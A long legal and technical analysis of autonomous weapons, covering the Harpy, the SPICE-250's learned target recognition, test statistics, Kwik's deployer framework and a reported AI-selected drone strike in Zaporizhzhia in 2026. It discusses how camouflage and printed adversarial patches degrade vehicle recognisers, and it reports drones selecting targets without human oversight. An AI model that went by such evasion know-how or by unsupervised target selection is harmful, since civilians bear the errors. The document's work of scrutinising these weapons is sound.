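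Choosing IAI's Mini Harpy, which has a camera as well as a radar seeker, may be the better precaution. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) lists the ability to abort an attack and try again, and the defence publisher Janes quotes IAI as saying that operators can stop an attack at any stage. An operator who saw the hospital could call off the strike. But Palladyne AI's *Mini HARPY* lists a fully autonomous mode as well as one with a person in the loop, so the camera adds this protection only if the commander chooses to keep a person in the loop.

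The Mini Harpy has a range of 100 kilometres and, according to Palladyne AI, at least 80 minutes of endurance, so it could not replace a Harpy deep in enemy territory. The enemy might also jam its link. But if the Mini Harpy can reach the area and its link is likely to keep working, the commander would find it hard to justify sending a Harpy near the hospital.

The Harpy cannot, under any setting, detect a medical facility that is missing from the map, such as a school that became a clinic last week. It also has no setting for assessing the radar's military value, which may be high while the aircraft are approaching and much lower once they have passed.

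#### A civilian emitter with a similar signature

The airport has a weather radar whose signal resembles that of an air-defence radar. The danger here is a failure to verify the target, because the Harpy could strike a civilian object while working as its engineers intended.

The enemy's behaviour makes this more likely. Air-defence crews that fear anti-radiation weapons have good reason to transmit only briefly, whereas a weather radar may run all day. Suppose ten military radars each transmit 5 per cent of the time and two civilian ones transmit constantly. At any moment, an average of 0.5 military radars and two civilian ones are transmitting. If the library matches 95 per cent of the military radars and wrongly matches 1 per cent of the civilian ones, about 4 per cent of matches will be false. If the military radars also transmitted constantly, the figure would be about 0.2 per cent.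 The library's error rates are the same in both cases, so a commander could not see the difference in a test report.

Before launch, staff can record the civilian emissions in the area and compare them with the library, which is more useful than relying on an average. A particular radar's signal is fairly regular, so it will probably match either nearly every time or hardly ever, and testing it will show which. If it matches, staff can move the loitering area away from the airport, remove the library entry that causes the match, or require a closer match.

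A stricter match can address doubt about a radar's type, but only information about the particular radar can settle who uses it. Sari argues that a weapon properly applies the Protocol's presumption of civilian use in case of doubt if it holds its fire whenever confidence in a match is too low. But if the airport has bought the same model as the enemy's air force, the match will be excellent and the weapon will attack with high confidence.

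If the enemy feeds data from the airport's radar to its missile batteries, that use may make the radar a military objective. The radar may stop being one when the enemy disconnects it, though its signal could be identical before and after. A commander who wanted to attack it would need current intelligence about the connection and a weapon aimed at that radar, because adding its signature to a Harpy's library would expose every similar civilian radar in the area to attack.

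#### A radar that moves into a town

At launch, the nearest enemy radar stands in a field 12 kilometres from the town. An hour later its crew packs up, drives to the market square and starts transmitting again. The radar is still a military objective, but the commander estimated the civilian harm from a strike in the field.

Sari's argument about timing is most persuasive here. The commander may have judged proportionality carefully at launch, but that judgement no longer fits the attack. The ICRC would answer that the commander should have allowed for this, because mobile radars obviously move. That is also right, and it shows how demanding the ICRC's test is. At 40 kilometres an hour, the drive takes 18 minutes, a thirtieth of the nine-hour mission.

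A time limit alone is therefore a weak remedy. To be sure of hitting the radar before it could reach the town, the Harpy would have to strike within 18 minutes of the last sighting. That is close to firing a HARM at a known radar, and it gives up most of the benefit of a weapon that can wait. Excluding the town and a margin around it works better, if the setting limits where the Harpy can strike as well as where it can fly. However, the radar's crew can then escape by driving into the town.

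New intelligence helps only if somebody can act on it. A surveillance drone might show the radar arriving in the market square. If a strike there would cause excessive harm, the commander would have a duty to call off the attack but could not do so without a link to the Harpy. The commander might still be able to warn people in the town, but a few minutes would not be enough to empty the market.

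The ICRC would not accept the Harpy's lack of a link as an excuse if another suitable weapon with a link had been available. If none was, and the loitering area cannot exclude the town, the commander should not launch the Harpy and has to wait until the aircraft can take another route or ground forces can watch the radar.

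## SPICE-250: learned recognition and what tests can show

The SPICE-250, a glide bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, finds its target in camera images. Software derived the rule it uses to tell a launcher from a lorry from examples. An engineer can read a Harpy's signature library entry by entry, but nobody wrote down the SPICE-250's rule, so a commander has to judge the bomb mostly by its test results and needs to know how much a good result proves.

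### What Rafael has described

In *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250*, Valpolini (2019) relays Rafael's announcement of automatic target recognition for the SPICE-250 bomb. The pilot selects a type of target during the flight and allocates a target to each bomb. After release, the bomb steers by inertial navigation, which needs no satellite signal. Near the targets it switches to recognition mode, picks out its target in the camera image and homes in on it, "either autonomously or with a human-in-the-loop". It can glide 100 kilometres and carries a warhead of about 75 kilograms.

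Gideon Weiss, a Rafael marketing executive, described the recognition in C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019). It relies on a deep-learning algorithm and on 3D models of the targets, which the user uploads to the bomb. It is supposed to distinguish a convoy of interest from vehicles that the software has learned to ignore. Weiss said that recognition becomes more robust as the modelling data become more representative of the target. This is true, but it also means that recognition will be less robust where the data are not representative.

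Weiss also said that flight tests had proved the recognition robust, but gave no error rates. Rafael calls the SPICE family combat-proven, but that is weak evidence about this feature. The family has been in service since 2003, and a year after the announcement the SPICE-250 was not yet operational, according to FlightGlobal's *Rafael’s latest Spice missile identifies its target using artificial intelligence*. Egozi's *AI-Enhanced SPICE 250 ER Extends Rafael’s Precision Strike Reach* later describes the SPICE-250 itself as combat-proven. But SPICE bombs can also navigate by comparing the ground with stored terrain data, so a successful strike may not have involved learned recognition.

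Mission planners can program the target type, the allocated target and, according to Weiss, the required recognition probability, but they cannot change the camera, the warhead or the trained algorithm. The bomb's two-way data link with video lets an operator abort the attack or choose another target until a few seconds before impact, which is much more control than a Harpy allows.

### The assigned target and the open search

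In the use that Rafael describes, a person has chosen the target, so the SPICE-250 would fall outside the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons.

The recognition software still matters a good deal. FlightGlobal reports that Rafael intends the bomb mainly for moving targets. If the bomb averages 200 metres per second over its full range, the flight takes a little over eight minutes, and a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers more than eight kilometres in that time. The bomb has to find that vehicle again among whatever else is on the road. If it selects a similar-looking vehicle instead, the pilot's careful choice has not protected anyone, unless an operator watching the video notices.

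Sari models a hypothetical weapon on the SPICE-250 but gives it a much wider task. An operator sends it to search an area for two kinds of target, such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, without knowing where any of them are. People still choose and approve the target categories, build the target profiles, set how certain a match must be and decide which targets have priority. The weapon detects and classifies objects, ranks those that qualify, distributes its attack among them and tracks each chosen target until the strike.

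C4ISRNET asked Weiss whether the SPICE-250's software would select a secondary target if it could not find the one a person had chosen. Weiss replied that this was a matter for the user's policies and rules of engagement. Sari concludes that the operator can move the boundary between human and machine. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, since the C4ISRNET article describes automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade if enough customers wanted it. A commander would have to find out whether the installed version breaks off the attack, which is the safe response, when it cannot find the assigned target.

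The wider task gives the machine a larger share of target verification than a Harpy has, for two reasons. First, a Harpy dives as soon as it has a match, whereas Sari's weapon has to keep track of one vehicle from detection to impact. If a launcher drives under a bridge and a lorry comes out on the other side, a correct classification a minute earlier is no help. Second, Sari's weapon does not identify an object by the feature that makes it a target.

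### Stand-in features

Engineers train a deep-learning recogniser on labelled images, which may be photographs or pictures generated from 3D models. A neural network, a long chain of simple calculations, turns each image into a score for every type of object. Training software compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the errors. After many rounds, engineers freeze the weights and load the network into the weapon. In flight, the network scores the camera image, and the weapon treats an object as a match if its score for "launcher" exceeds the threshold.

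The network learns from labelled images, without being given a definition of a launcher. Training reinforces any pattern that separates the labels, and the easiest pattern may have nothing to do with launch rails. If most of the launchers in the training images stood on sand and most of the lorries on asphalt, the network could learn to tell them apart by the colour of the ground.

Sari calls such patterns proxy features because they stand in for the legally relevant ones. A Harpy confirms its target by detecting the emission that defines the target category. The learned recogniser uses proxies instead, so its reliability depends on how closely they match the legally relevant features.

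In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured how much a recogniser can depend on parts of a radar image other than the vehicle. Each image showed one vehicle. In a standard set of ten military vehicles, a network trained on whole images identified 99.1 per cent correctly. Shaya then covered the vehicle in every image, leaving only a narrow frame of the surrounding ground, and trained the network again. It still identified 73.3 per cent correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a newer set of 40 civilian vehicles, the network identified 90.8 per cent correctly from whole images and 63.3 per cent with the vehicle covered, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing.

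The second set was supposed to avoid this problem because its makers had collected images in several places. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better. With the vehicle covered, it scored four to six points higher than the ordinary network. Their scores on whole images were practically the same, so nobody could have detected the difference from the headline accuracy.

A learned recogniser's mistakes are harder to foresee than a signature library's. Before a Harpy mission, staff can check the library against the civilian radars in the area. A learned recogniser, however, may mistake a lorry for a launcher only when it views the lorry from the left, in low sun, with a ladder on its roof. It has no entry that an engineer could read to discover this or delete to correct it.

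### What a clean test proves

Suppose engineers show the recogniser n lorries and it matches none of them to a launcher. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

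So a recogniser that makes no mistakes on 300 lorries could still have an error rate of 1 per cent. A recogniser with that error rate would pass the test about one time in twenty. The engineers need 3,000 trials without a mistake to lower the bound on the error rate to 0.1 per cent, and 30,000 to lower it to 0.01 per cent. One mistake among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

Testing the recogniser by dropping 3,000 bombs at lorries is impractical, but engineers can run it on recorded or simulated images instead. This makes it easy to run many trials, but they may not be independent. If the 300 trials are ten lorries photographed from 30 angles each, and one lorry model in ten fools the network, the mistakes will come in clusters. Treating the test as ten trials gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 26 per cent. Shaya warns that images of the same vehicle from neighbouring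 angles are near-duplicates, so randomly splitting a collection puts almost the same picture into both the training and test sets. The test score then partly reflects memorisation of the training images.

The bound also holds only if the trials are a random sample of what the weapon will meet on its mission. A test of 30,000 lorries on a dry range in summer gives a precise error rate for those conditions, but it puts no limit on the error rate in a snowbound town, and more trials on the range would not help.

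### The same recogniser in two places

A commander can sometimes make up for an unfavourable mix of launchers and lorries by changing the settings. The invented recogniser described earlier detects 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of lorries for launchers. In a rear area where an enemy missile brigade is assembling, with 50 launchers and 10 lorries, it would match 47.5 launchers and 0.1 lorries on average, so 99.8 per cent of its matches would be correct.

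The brigade then disperses into a region with ordinary traffic, and the new search area contains 5 launchers and 495 lorries. The expected matches are now 4.75 launchers and 4.95 lorries, so only 49 per cent of matches are correct, which fails to meet even the Norwegian standard.

The commander cannot retrain the network that evening but can change the settings. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces detection to 80 per cent of launchers and false matches to 0.1 per cent of lorries. Suppose also that the busiest road carries 450 of the lorries and one of the launchers, and that staff can exclude that road from the search area.

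| Setting | Launchers matched, of 5 | Lorries matched | Share of matches that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, whole area | 4.75 | 4.95 | 49% |
| Stricter threshold, whole area | 4.0 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Original threshold, road excluded | 3.8 | 0.45 | 89% |
| Stricter threshold, road excluded | 3.2 | 0.05 | 99% |

With the stricter threshold, one in five launchers escapes recognition, wherever it is. Excluding the road spares only the launcher on it, but the enemy may notice that launchers there survive and send the rest there. With both changes, more than a third of the launchers escape, and they may go on to kill people. The commander could also keep a person watching the video, which requires a working link and, as the experiments on automation bias suggest, somebody who can see what the recogniser got wrong. A shorter search would encounter fewer passing lorries but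 miss launchers that appear later.

To rely on the second row, the commander needs evidence that the stricter threshold really gives a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent. If the engineers tried that setting on 300 lorries and saw no false match, the true rate could still be 1 per cent, and then only 45 per cent of the matches would be launchers. Excluding the road depends on a traffic count, which staff can check themselves, rather than on such a precise estimate.

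### New ground, foliage and printed patterns

In the example, only the proportion of launchers to lorries changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses "label shift" for changes in the set of categories while each category looks the same as before, and "covariate shift" for changes in the inputs themselves, such as brightness or contrast. In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct label changes. This happens when an army commandeers civilian lorries, and a camera cannot detect the change from the lorry alone.

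A change in the inputs can be far more damaging than the example suggests. Shaya trained the network on radar images of civilian vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on the same types of vehicle at a factory, in a city and in woodland. It was right on 96.8 per cent of held-out images from the training scenes, but on only 22.8 per cent of images from the new scenes. Covering the background raised this to 30.8 per cent, so the unfamiliar ground had been misleading the network. It was still wrong about most vehicles, so the background accounts for only part of the loss.

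Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. It averaged 83 to 89 per cent at the training angles, but fell to 57 per cent when the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees away from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees away and 26 per cent at 45. Shaya found that spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. If mission planners can choose how steeply a weapon approaches, they should choose an angle at which engineers have tested it.

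These percentages do not transfer to the SPICE-250, because it has a camera instead of a radar and because telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling a launcher from a lorry. But the size of the fall shows that a recogniser with an excellent score in one place can become nearly useless a few kilometres away, without any fault that a maintenance crew could find.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) studied camouflage using ordinary photographs, which are closer to what a bomb's camera records. They trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, and tested it on seven of those types, using 190 pictures without camouflage and 303 with it. The detector's score, out of 100 for finding the vehicle and naming its type, fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. The score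 was lowest for foliage, at 54.1, followed by netting at 60.4. It was 75.4 for multi-spectral camouflage, which changes the surface but leaves the outline largely intact.

Most of the photographs were close-ups from the ground, in which the vehicles remained clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Confusing one tank with another does not endanger civilians, though it may endanger allies. From several kilometres up, camouflage would probably hide some vehicles completely. There were also few camouflaged pictures, all from the web, and Stein and colleagues used only one detector.

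An enemy can also design a pattern to defeat the software. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed patterns on or around a car and photographed it from above. With the arrangement that worked best outdoors, the detector's confidence that an object was there fell to between about 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. The detector was fairly old, and they assumed an attacker who knows everything about it, which makes this close to a worst case. A different arrangement had worked best in their simulations, so testers who try out countermeasures only on a computer may prepare for the wrong one.

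Both studies concern vehicles that become harder to find. This is a problem for lorry drivers as well as for the attacker, because the better the enemy hides, the larger the share of mistakes among the objects the weapon strikes. If camouflage reduced the invented recogniser's detection rate from 95 to 50 per cent in the busy area, the recogniser would match 2.5 launchers and still match 4.95 lorries, so only about a third of its matches would be right.

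There is less evidence on weather. This matters more for the SPICE-250, which uses a camera, than for the radar systems Shaya studied, because radar works in any weather and a camera does not. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) checks robustness by adding simulated rain to images of vehicles. That is an easy way to find obvious weaknesses, but a programmer decides what simulated rain looks like, and real rain also darkens paint, splashes mud over markings and leaves drops on the window in front of the camera.

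### Kwik on what a deployer must know

Testing cannot cover every combination of ground, light, weather and enemy behaviour, so somebody has to define the conditions in which the results apply. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, proposed a way to do this in a 2024 book, summarised in the Lieber Institute's *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024). Kwik writes from the position of the "deployer", a commander who already has the weapon and must decide whether and how to use it.

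The central concept is the intended operational environment, a description of the conditions of use that programmers, reviewers and commanders agree on. Kwik's example is "medium-to-low-density towns and suburbs, against regular forces, daytime, no extreme weather". Engineers design and test the weapon, and lawyers review it, for those conditions. A commander can rely on that work when using the weapon within them, but not outside them.

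*Jonathan Kwik, Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (Laugrand, 2025) reviews the book in more detail. The deployer has to know the system's properties, including how well it distinguishes targets and how opaque it is, the environment, such as the weather and the density of civilian objects, and the mission's limits on time, area and types of target. The commander can make up for weakness in one of these by adjusting another. For example, if a weapon cannot tell a tram from a tank, the commander can confine it to an area without trams. Kwik also expects the deployer to consider what the enemy might do, such as misleading the sensors or corrupting the training data years earlier.

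Kwik does not expect commanders to become AI experts. Battlefield experience would not teach an officer that a reflection from a stained-glass window can disrupt a recogniser. The state therefore has to provide the description of the environment, the accuracy figures and the training, and the commander has to apply them to the mission. This division of work is sensible, and it deals with the main weakness in Corn's argument for moving responsibility to developers, which is that developers cannot know where the weapon will be used.

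The book also discusses what Laugrand translates as deliberate ignorance, where commanders could learn about a weapon's risks from its earlier strikes but choose not to look. This would be hard to excuse with the SPICE-250. According to C4ISRNET, its carrying rack automatically records video or still images of the whole approach until impact. A unit therefore has a record of what the recogniser selected in each earlier launch.

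#### Where the account is open to objection

Laugrand finds the book too technical for readers who do not already know both the law and the technology, and thinks it sometimes covers the legal rules too quickly. Sari argues in a footnote that Kwik recognises the difficulty of judging proportionality before the weapon has found its target, but does not work out the full implications. A good description of the environment does not solve that difficulty, because it can establish that the recogniser works in suburbs but not what will be standing beside the launcher.

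The description may be too vague. Two officers could easily disagree about whether a town has medium density, and in the invented example the weapon is right either 99.8 or 49 per cent of the time, depending on the number of lorries. A limit such as "no more than ten lorries for every launcher" would be more useful. The people who write the description must also know which conditions matter. They have no reason to list the type of soil, for example, until somebody covers the vehicles in the images.

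According to Laugrand, Kwik argues that using a weapon outside the scenarios it was designed for, or without a person first validating the targets, should in itself count as an indiscriminate attack. This is attractive as a working rule because it prevents optimistic guesses, but it seems too strict as a rule of law. Suppose a commander uses a weapon designed for suburbs against launchers in a desert that patrols have found to be empty. The recogniser may miss every launcher, but there is nobody for it to hit by mistake. It would be better to presume that using a weapon in either of these ways is unlawful unless the commander has specific evidence that the attack is safe, such as the patrols' reports.

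Finally, the weapon may fail inside its intended environment. Kwik describes an invented case in a later paper, *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2025). Autonomous drones kill several civilians because a pattern in the local traditional clothing misleads the software when seen from one particular angle. The testers had included local clothing but not that angle. The commanders did everything the law required, so the first deaths may be a genuine accident. But several platoons using the same drones have similar incidents during the month, and Kwik argues that a system for reporting and analysing failures could have prevented many of them.

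Kwik offers this as best practice, not as a strict legal requirement. But the law may require it in the case of the later deaths. Once the first report exists, other commanders could reasonably learn of the fault, and the duty to do everything feasible applies to them when they plan the next attack. An army with no way to pass the report on would struggle to argue that its commanders could not feasibly have known.

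### When an update needs new tests and a new review

Rafael wants to improve the recogniser from recorded strikes. Weiss told C4ISRNET that the updates must be more agile than the enemy's ability to conceal or change its appearance. Stein and colleagues showed how much retraining can help. They used image-editing software to add camouflage to some training pictures, and the retrained detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9. Its score on vehicles without camouflage did not fall.

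But on multi-spectral camouflage, the same retraining lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9, though the results varied enough between three training runs that the drop may be due to chance. A force whose enemy used that kind of camouflage would still want to know about the possible drop before installing the update, and a test of the overall score would not reveal it.

Shaya found a similar effect when a library is only partly complete. When no vehicle type had training images from an angle 45 degrees away from the rest, the network correctly identified 22.4 per cent of vehicles seen from that angle. When most types did have such images, accuracy for the types without them fell to 9.0 per cent, and the network assigned most of their images to types it knew from that angle. In a weapon, adding good pictures of launchers could therefore make some lorries more likely to be matched to launchers,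 even if the data on lorries stayed the same. Retraining a network can change its response to everything, whereas changing one entry in a signature library leaves the others as they were.

Directive 3000.09's rule on new tests and the ICRC's rule on new legal reviews would apply to a recogniser like this one roughly as follows.

| Change | New tests | New legal review |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold moved within the range already tested | No | No |
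| Same software, unfamiliar terrain or season | Yes, with images from such conditions | Yes, if the earlier review did not cover them |
| Software unrelated to recognition, such as the aircraft interface | Yes, to confirm that matches are unchanged | No, if they are |
| Retraining on the same target types | Yes, on every type of object, including civilian ones | Yes |
| New target type | Yes, on every type of object | Yes, including whether the type is a lawful target |

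A new review can build on the previous one. If the sensor, warhead and target types are the same, lawyers can concentrate on how the error rates have changed and whether the weapon still suits its intended environment. Engineers can prepare a fixed set of test images, keep it out of the training data and run every version on it within hours. They also need fresh images, because developers who see results from the same test after every update will gradually tune the network to pass it.

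Software that adjusts itself during a mission cannot fit this procedure. Sari notes that if "learning" means the weapon changes its own target profiles or thresholds, it becomes harder to tell whether it is applying a person's legal category or remaking it. Rafael's announcement describes learning before the strike, and Weiss spoke of using recorded data after earlier launches, so the SPICE-250 does not appear to work that way. Engineers can test each new version before anyone flies with it.

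A state bound by Article 36 must carry out its own legal review of a weapon it buys, whatever the maker has already done. Its purchase contract should therefore give it the right to test each update and to learn what data went into it. If an update arrives without that information shortly before a mission, the commander is usually better off using the older version, because its errors have been counted.

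## The Zaporizhzhia drone strike of July 2026

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front line. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. Three people died: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) also reported nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy.

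Seven weeks later, the New York Times reported that the drone's onboard software had chosen what to strike. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Rafael described the SPICE-250's recognition software in public, but outsiders know about this drone's software only from people who took wrecks apart.

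### What the wreckage shows

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. It carries up to 5 kilograms of explosive for 30 to 60 kilometres, according to 24 Kanal's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ* (2026).

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the remains of this Molniya and of others that had struck the city. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its unencrypted data included images of the terrain and code that, according to the experts, showed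 what kinds of target the drone could recognise and attack.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but weaker evidence that it chose its own target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that it could have been following a programmed route. A pilot could also have steered it through a fibre-optic cable, though the wreck would then normally contain the spool. Bondar called the Nvidia module the "best evidence" that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI, but the same computer can also keep a drone on course by comparing the ground with stored images. The list of things to attack in the code is better evidence, since a drone that only has to navigate doesn't need one.

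The New York Times reporters saw and photographed two other drones that had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the one that killed three people does not appear in their article. The claim that it carried the same equipment comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with the drone's owner. The claim is plausible because the other drones were the same model and struck the same city, but identical airframes can carry different software or settings. Nvidia confirmed that it made the photographed hardware, but this does not show what the computer was doing on 6 July.

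Accounts of the target also differ. The Insider reports that engineers had trained the system to recognise propane tanks, while Censor.NET's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* (2026) lists petrol stations among the objects it could recognise. A drone that recognises tanks can choose where to aim within a station that a person has selected, but one that recognises stations might also select the station itself. The drone hit a wall, so investigators have inferred its target from what it could recognise and where it was heading.

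### What the operators intended

Investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to this particular station and let the software choose which object to hit. The terrain images support the first claim, because the drone could use them to stay on its programmed course. The operator's order is not known, so what the operator hoped to destroy, and why, can only be inferred.

The best evidence of intent is the wider campaign. Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues (2026) report in *Russia's new target* that, according to Ukrainian officials, Russian forces hit more than 200 petrol stations in June and July. CNN confirmed at least 30 videos of such attacks. Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor, Regina Kharchenko, counted 54 strikes aimed at stations in the city in the 24 days to 27 July, which killed four people, presumably including the three from 6 July. Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone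 attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026) reports that the Center for Information Resilience, a nonprofit that investigates war crimes, recorded 66 attacks on stations across Ukraine in June, up from 15 in May. Russia also used airstrikes and other kinds of drone against stations, so a fault in the Molniya's software cannot explain the campaign.

Russia does not appear to have answered the findings about this strike, but its defence ministry had already said that Russian forces had hit at least 25 petrol stations, according to *Russia Starves Ukrainian Army of Fuel With New Tactic* (2026), an article from the state-owned outlet Sputnik. The article presents the strikes as a way to cut off the army's fuel. Sputnik's *Russia Keeps Hammering Ukraine’s Energy Grid* (2026) describes strikes on fuel supplies as retaliation. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, has said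 that Russian forces strike only "military or near-military" objects, as Rambler's *В Кремле назвали цели ударов российских военных на Украине* reports.

The law has no category of "near-military" objects. Like the hotel and the bridge in the ICRC's examples, a petrol station can become a military objective only through its location or its use, present or intended. A station where an army unit regularly fills its lorries might qualify. The general argument that stations supply the army is too broad, because it would cover every station in the country. Viktor Kevliuk, a defence expert who spoke to the Kyiv Independent, thinks the campaign is aimed primarily at civilians, but also at restricting fuel in front-line areas. The aim of restricting fuel does not make a particular station a military objective.

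### Applying the duty to the possible orders

Russia and Ukraine are parties to Additional Protocol I, so the duties in Article 57 apply. What those duties required on 6 July depends on what the operators had ordered.

#### An attack on this station

If the commander sent the drone knowing that the station served only civilians, the attack was unlawful, however reliably the drone could find the propane tank. The Protocol forbids making civilians or civilian objects the target of an attack, and no military advantage can outweigh that. Proportionality and the other precautions limit the harm from attacks on military objectives, and they can't turn a civilian station into one. It doesn't help the commander that the drone hit a wall instead of the tank, or that software chose the tank, since a person had chosen the station.

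Mykhailo Tsypliakov, a policeman wounded by a second drone at another burning station, told CNN that the attacks were meant "to sow fear and panic". If that was the main purpose, the attack also broke a separate rule against violence intended primarily to terrorise civilians. An investigator who could prove either intention would not need to ask whether the commander had good reason to trust the drone.

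That question does arise if the commander believed the army was using this station. The commander would have to base that belief on information about the station itself, and weigh the expected harm to people at the pumps. Training the drone to aim at propane tanks makes this harm worse, since even a fairly small warhead may set a tank on fire or cause a second explosion. Fewer drivers might have been there at night. With a video link, a pilot could have seen the cars and turned the drone away, unless Ukrainian jamming blocked the link.

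The commander also had to ask whether this drone could reach a tank in a built-up street. According to The Insider, it failed to get round a building near the station. Staff could have found the building on a map or satellite image and, if they could program the final approach, chosen another direction. Tests of how well the software recognises tanks would not have revealed the problem, because they do not measure whether the drone can fly to one.

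#### A search for any station or tank

The operators may instead have let the drone strike any petrol station or propane tank it found in part of the city. Even perfect recognition would not then have kept it from hitting civilian stations, because camera images would not show whom a station supplies. Suppose, with invented figures, that the area has 20 stations, that the army uses one of them, and that the drone is equally likely to find any of them. If the drone made no recognition errors, 95 per cent of its strikes would still hit civilian stations.

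No test result could justify relying on the drone for that mission. The commander would have to verify every station in the area beforehand or confine the drone to the one the army was using. The ICRC has proposed limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, which would rule out this target profile.

#### A mistake

It is also possible that the operators sent the drone after something military, such as an army fuel lorry parked nearby, and that it turned towards the station by mistake. The reported code makes this less likely, since propane tanks were apparently among the drone's intended targets. But if it did happen, the commander's confidence in the software is the central issue.

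An unforeseeable error by a well-tested weapon may be an accident rather than a breach, but this weapon was experimental. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Russian forces typically launched up to ten of the new Molniyas at various times of day. By 6 July, the units involved could probably have learned from weeks of earlier flights. If drones on those flights had hit walls or the wrong objects, a commander who could have found this out had to take it into account. If nobody had recorded the results, the commander was testing the drone on the people of Zaporizhzhia without knowing how often it went wrong, which is close to what the ICRC calls "blind firing".

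### Locking on and choosing

Most of the drones with onboard recognition in this war use it only to follow a target that a pilot has chosen. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the video screen, and the software keeps it in view and steers the drone through the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the link. Because the pilot has looked at that particular vehicle before the software takes over, the main remaining risk is that the software loses it and follows something else. According to Meduza, machine vision had until now been used on a large scale only for this kind of locking on.

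When a drone selects its own target, nobody has looked at the object it will hit. Russia has been moving toward such drones since at least 2025. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed drone with a camera and an AI module to 19 June 2025. That drone also had a radio link, so an operator may still have picked its target. In October, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, which Frontliner describes as selecting targets independently. Like the Molniya, the V2U uses a Jetson Orin and navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the ground, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

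Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, thinks Russia used the V2U to train its neural network. Just before the Zaporizhzhia strike, he reported a Molniya with only a camera and a computer and called it a bad sign, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. He also said Russia and Ukraine were in the early stages of testing autonomous target selection in combat.

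Ukraine's own tests have received less scrutiny. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said, according to Censor.NET, that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea in recent months without killing any civilians. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in an earlier test near the town of Chasiv Yar, around mid-2024. If the report is true, this was a more troubling use than an attack on equipment, and the ICRC wants a treaty to ban such use. It was apparently not normal practice, since CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as still critical in decisions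 to engage.

Little evidence supports claims about how well these drones perform. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* gives a hit rate of 80 per cent, but this is a projection of what new Ukrainian drones could achieve if they succeeded. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a developer who sells computer-guided systems, says in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that such a system can spot a target sooner than a person can and be more agile, but he is describing what these systems can do in principle.

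Fedorov's claim of no civilian deaths is more specific, but he is a former minister describing his former ministry's weapons, used in territory where Ukraine cannot easily check who died. How much the claim shows also depends on the number of launches. If there were 30 and none killed a civilian, the rule from the section on the SPICE-250 gives an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the share of launches that kill a civilian.

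### What an investigator would need

To judge whether a commander had reason to rely on the drone, an investigator would have to reconstruct what the commander knew before launch. Russia has most of the necessary records, though Ukraine has some.

| Record | What it could establish | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Strike order and target file | Whether anyone had evidence that the army used this station | Russia |
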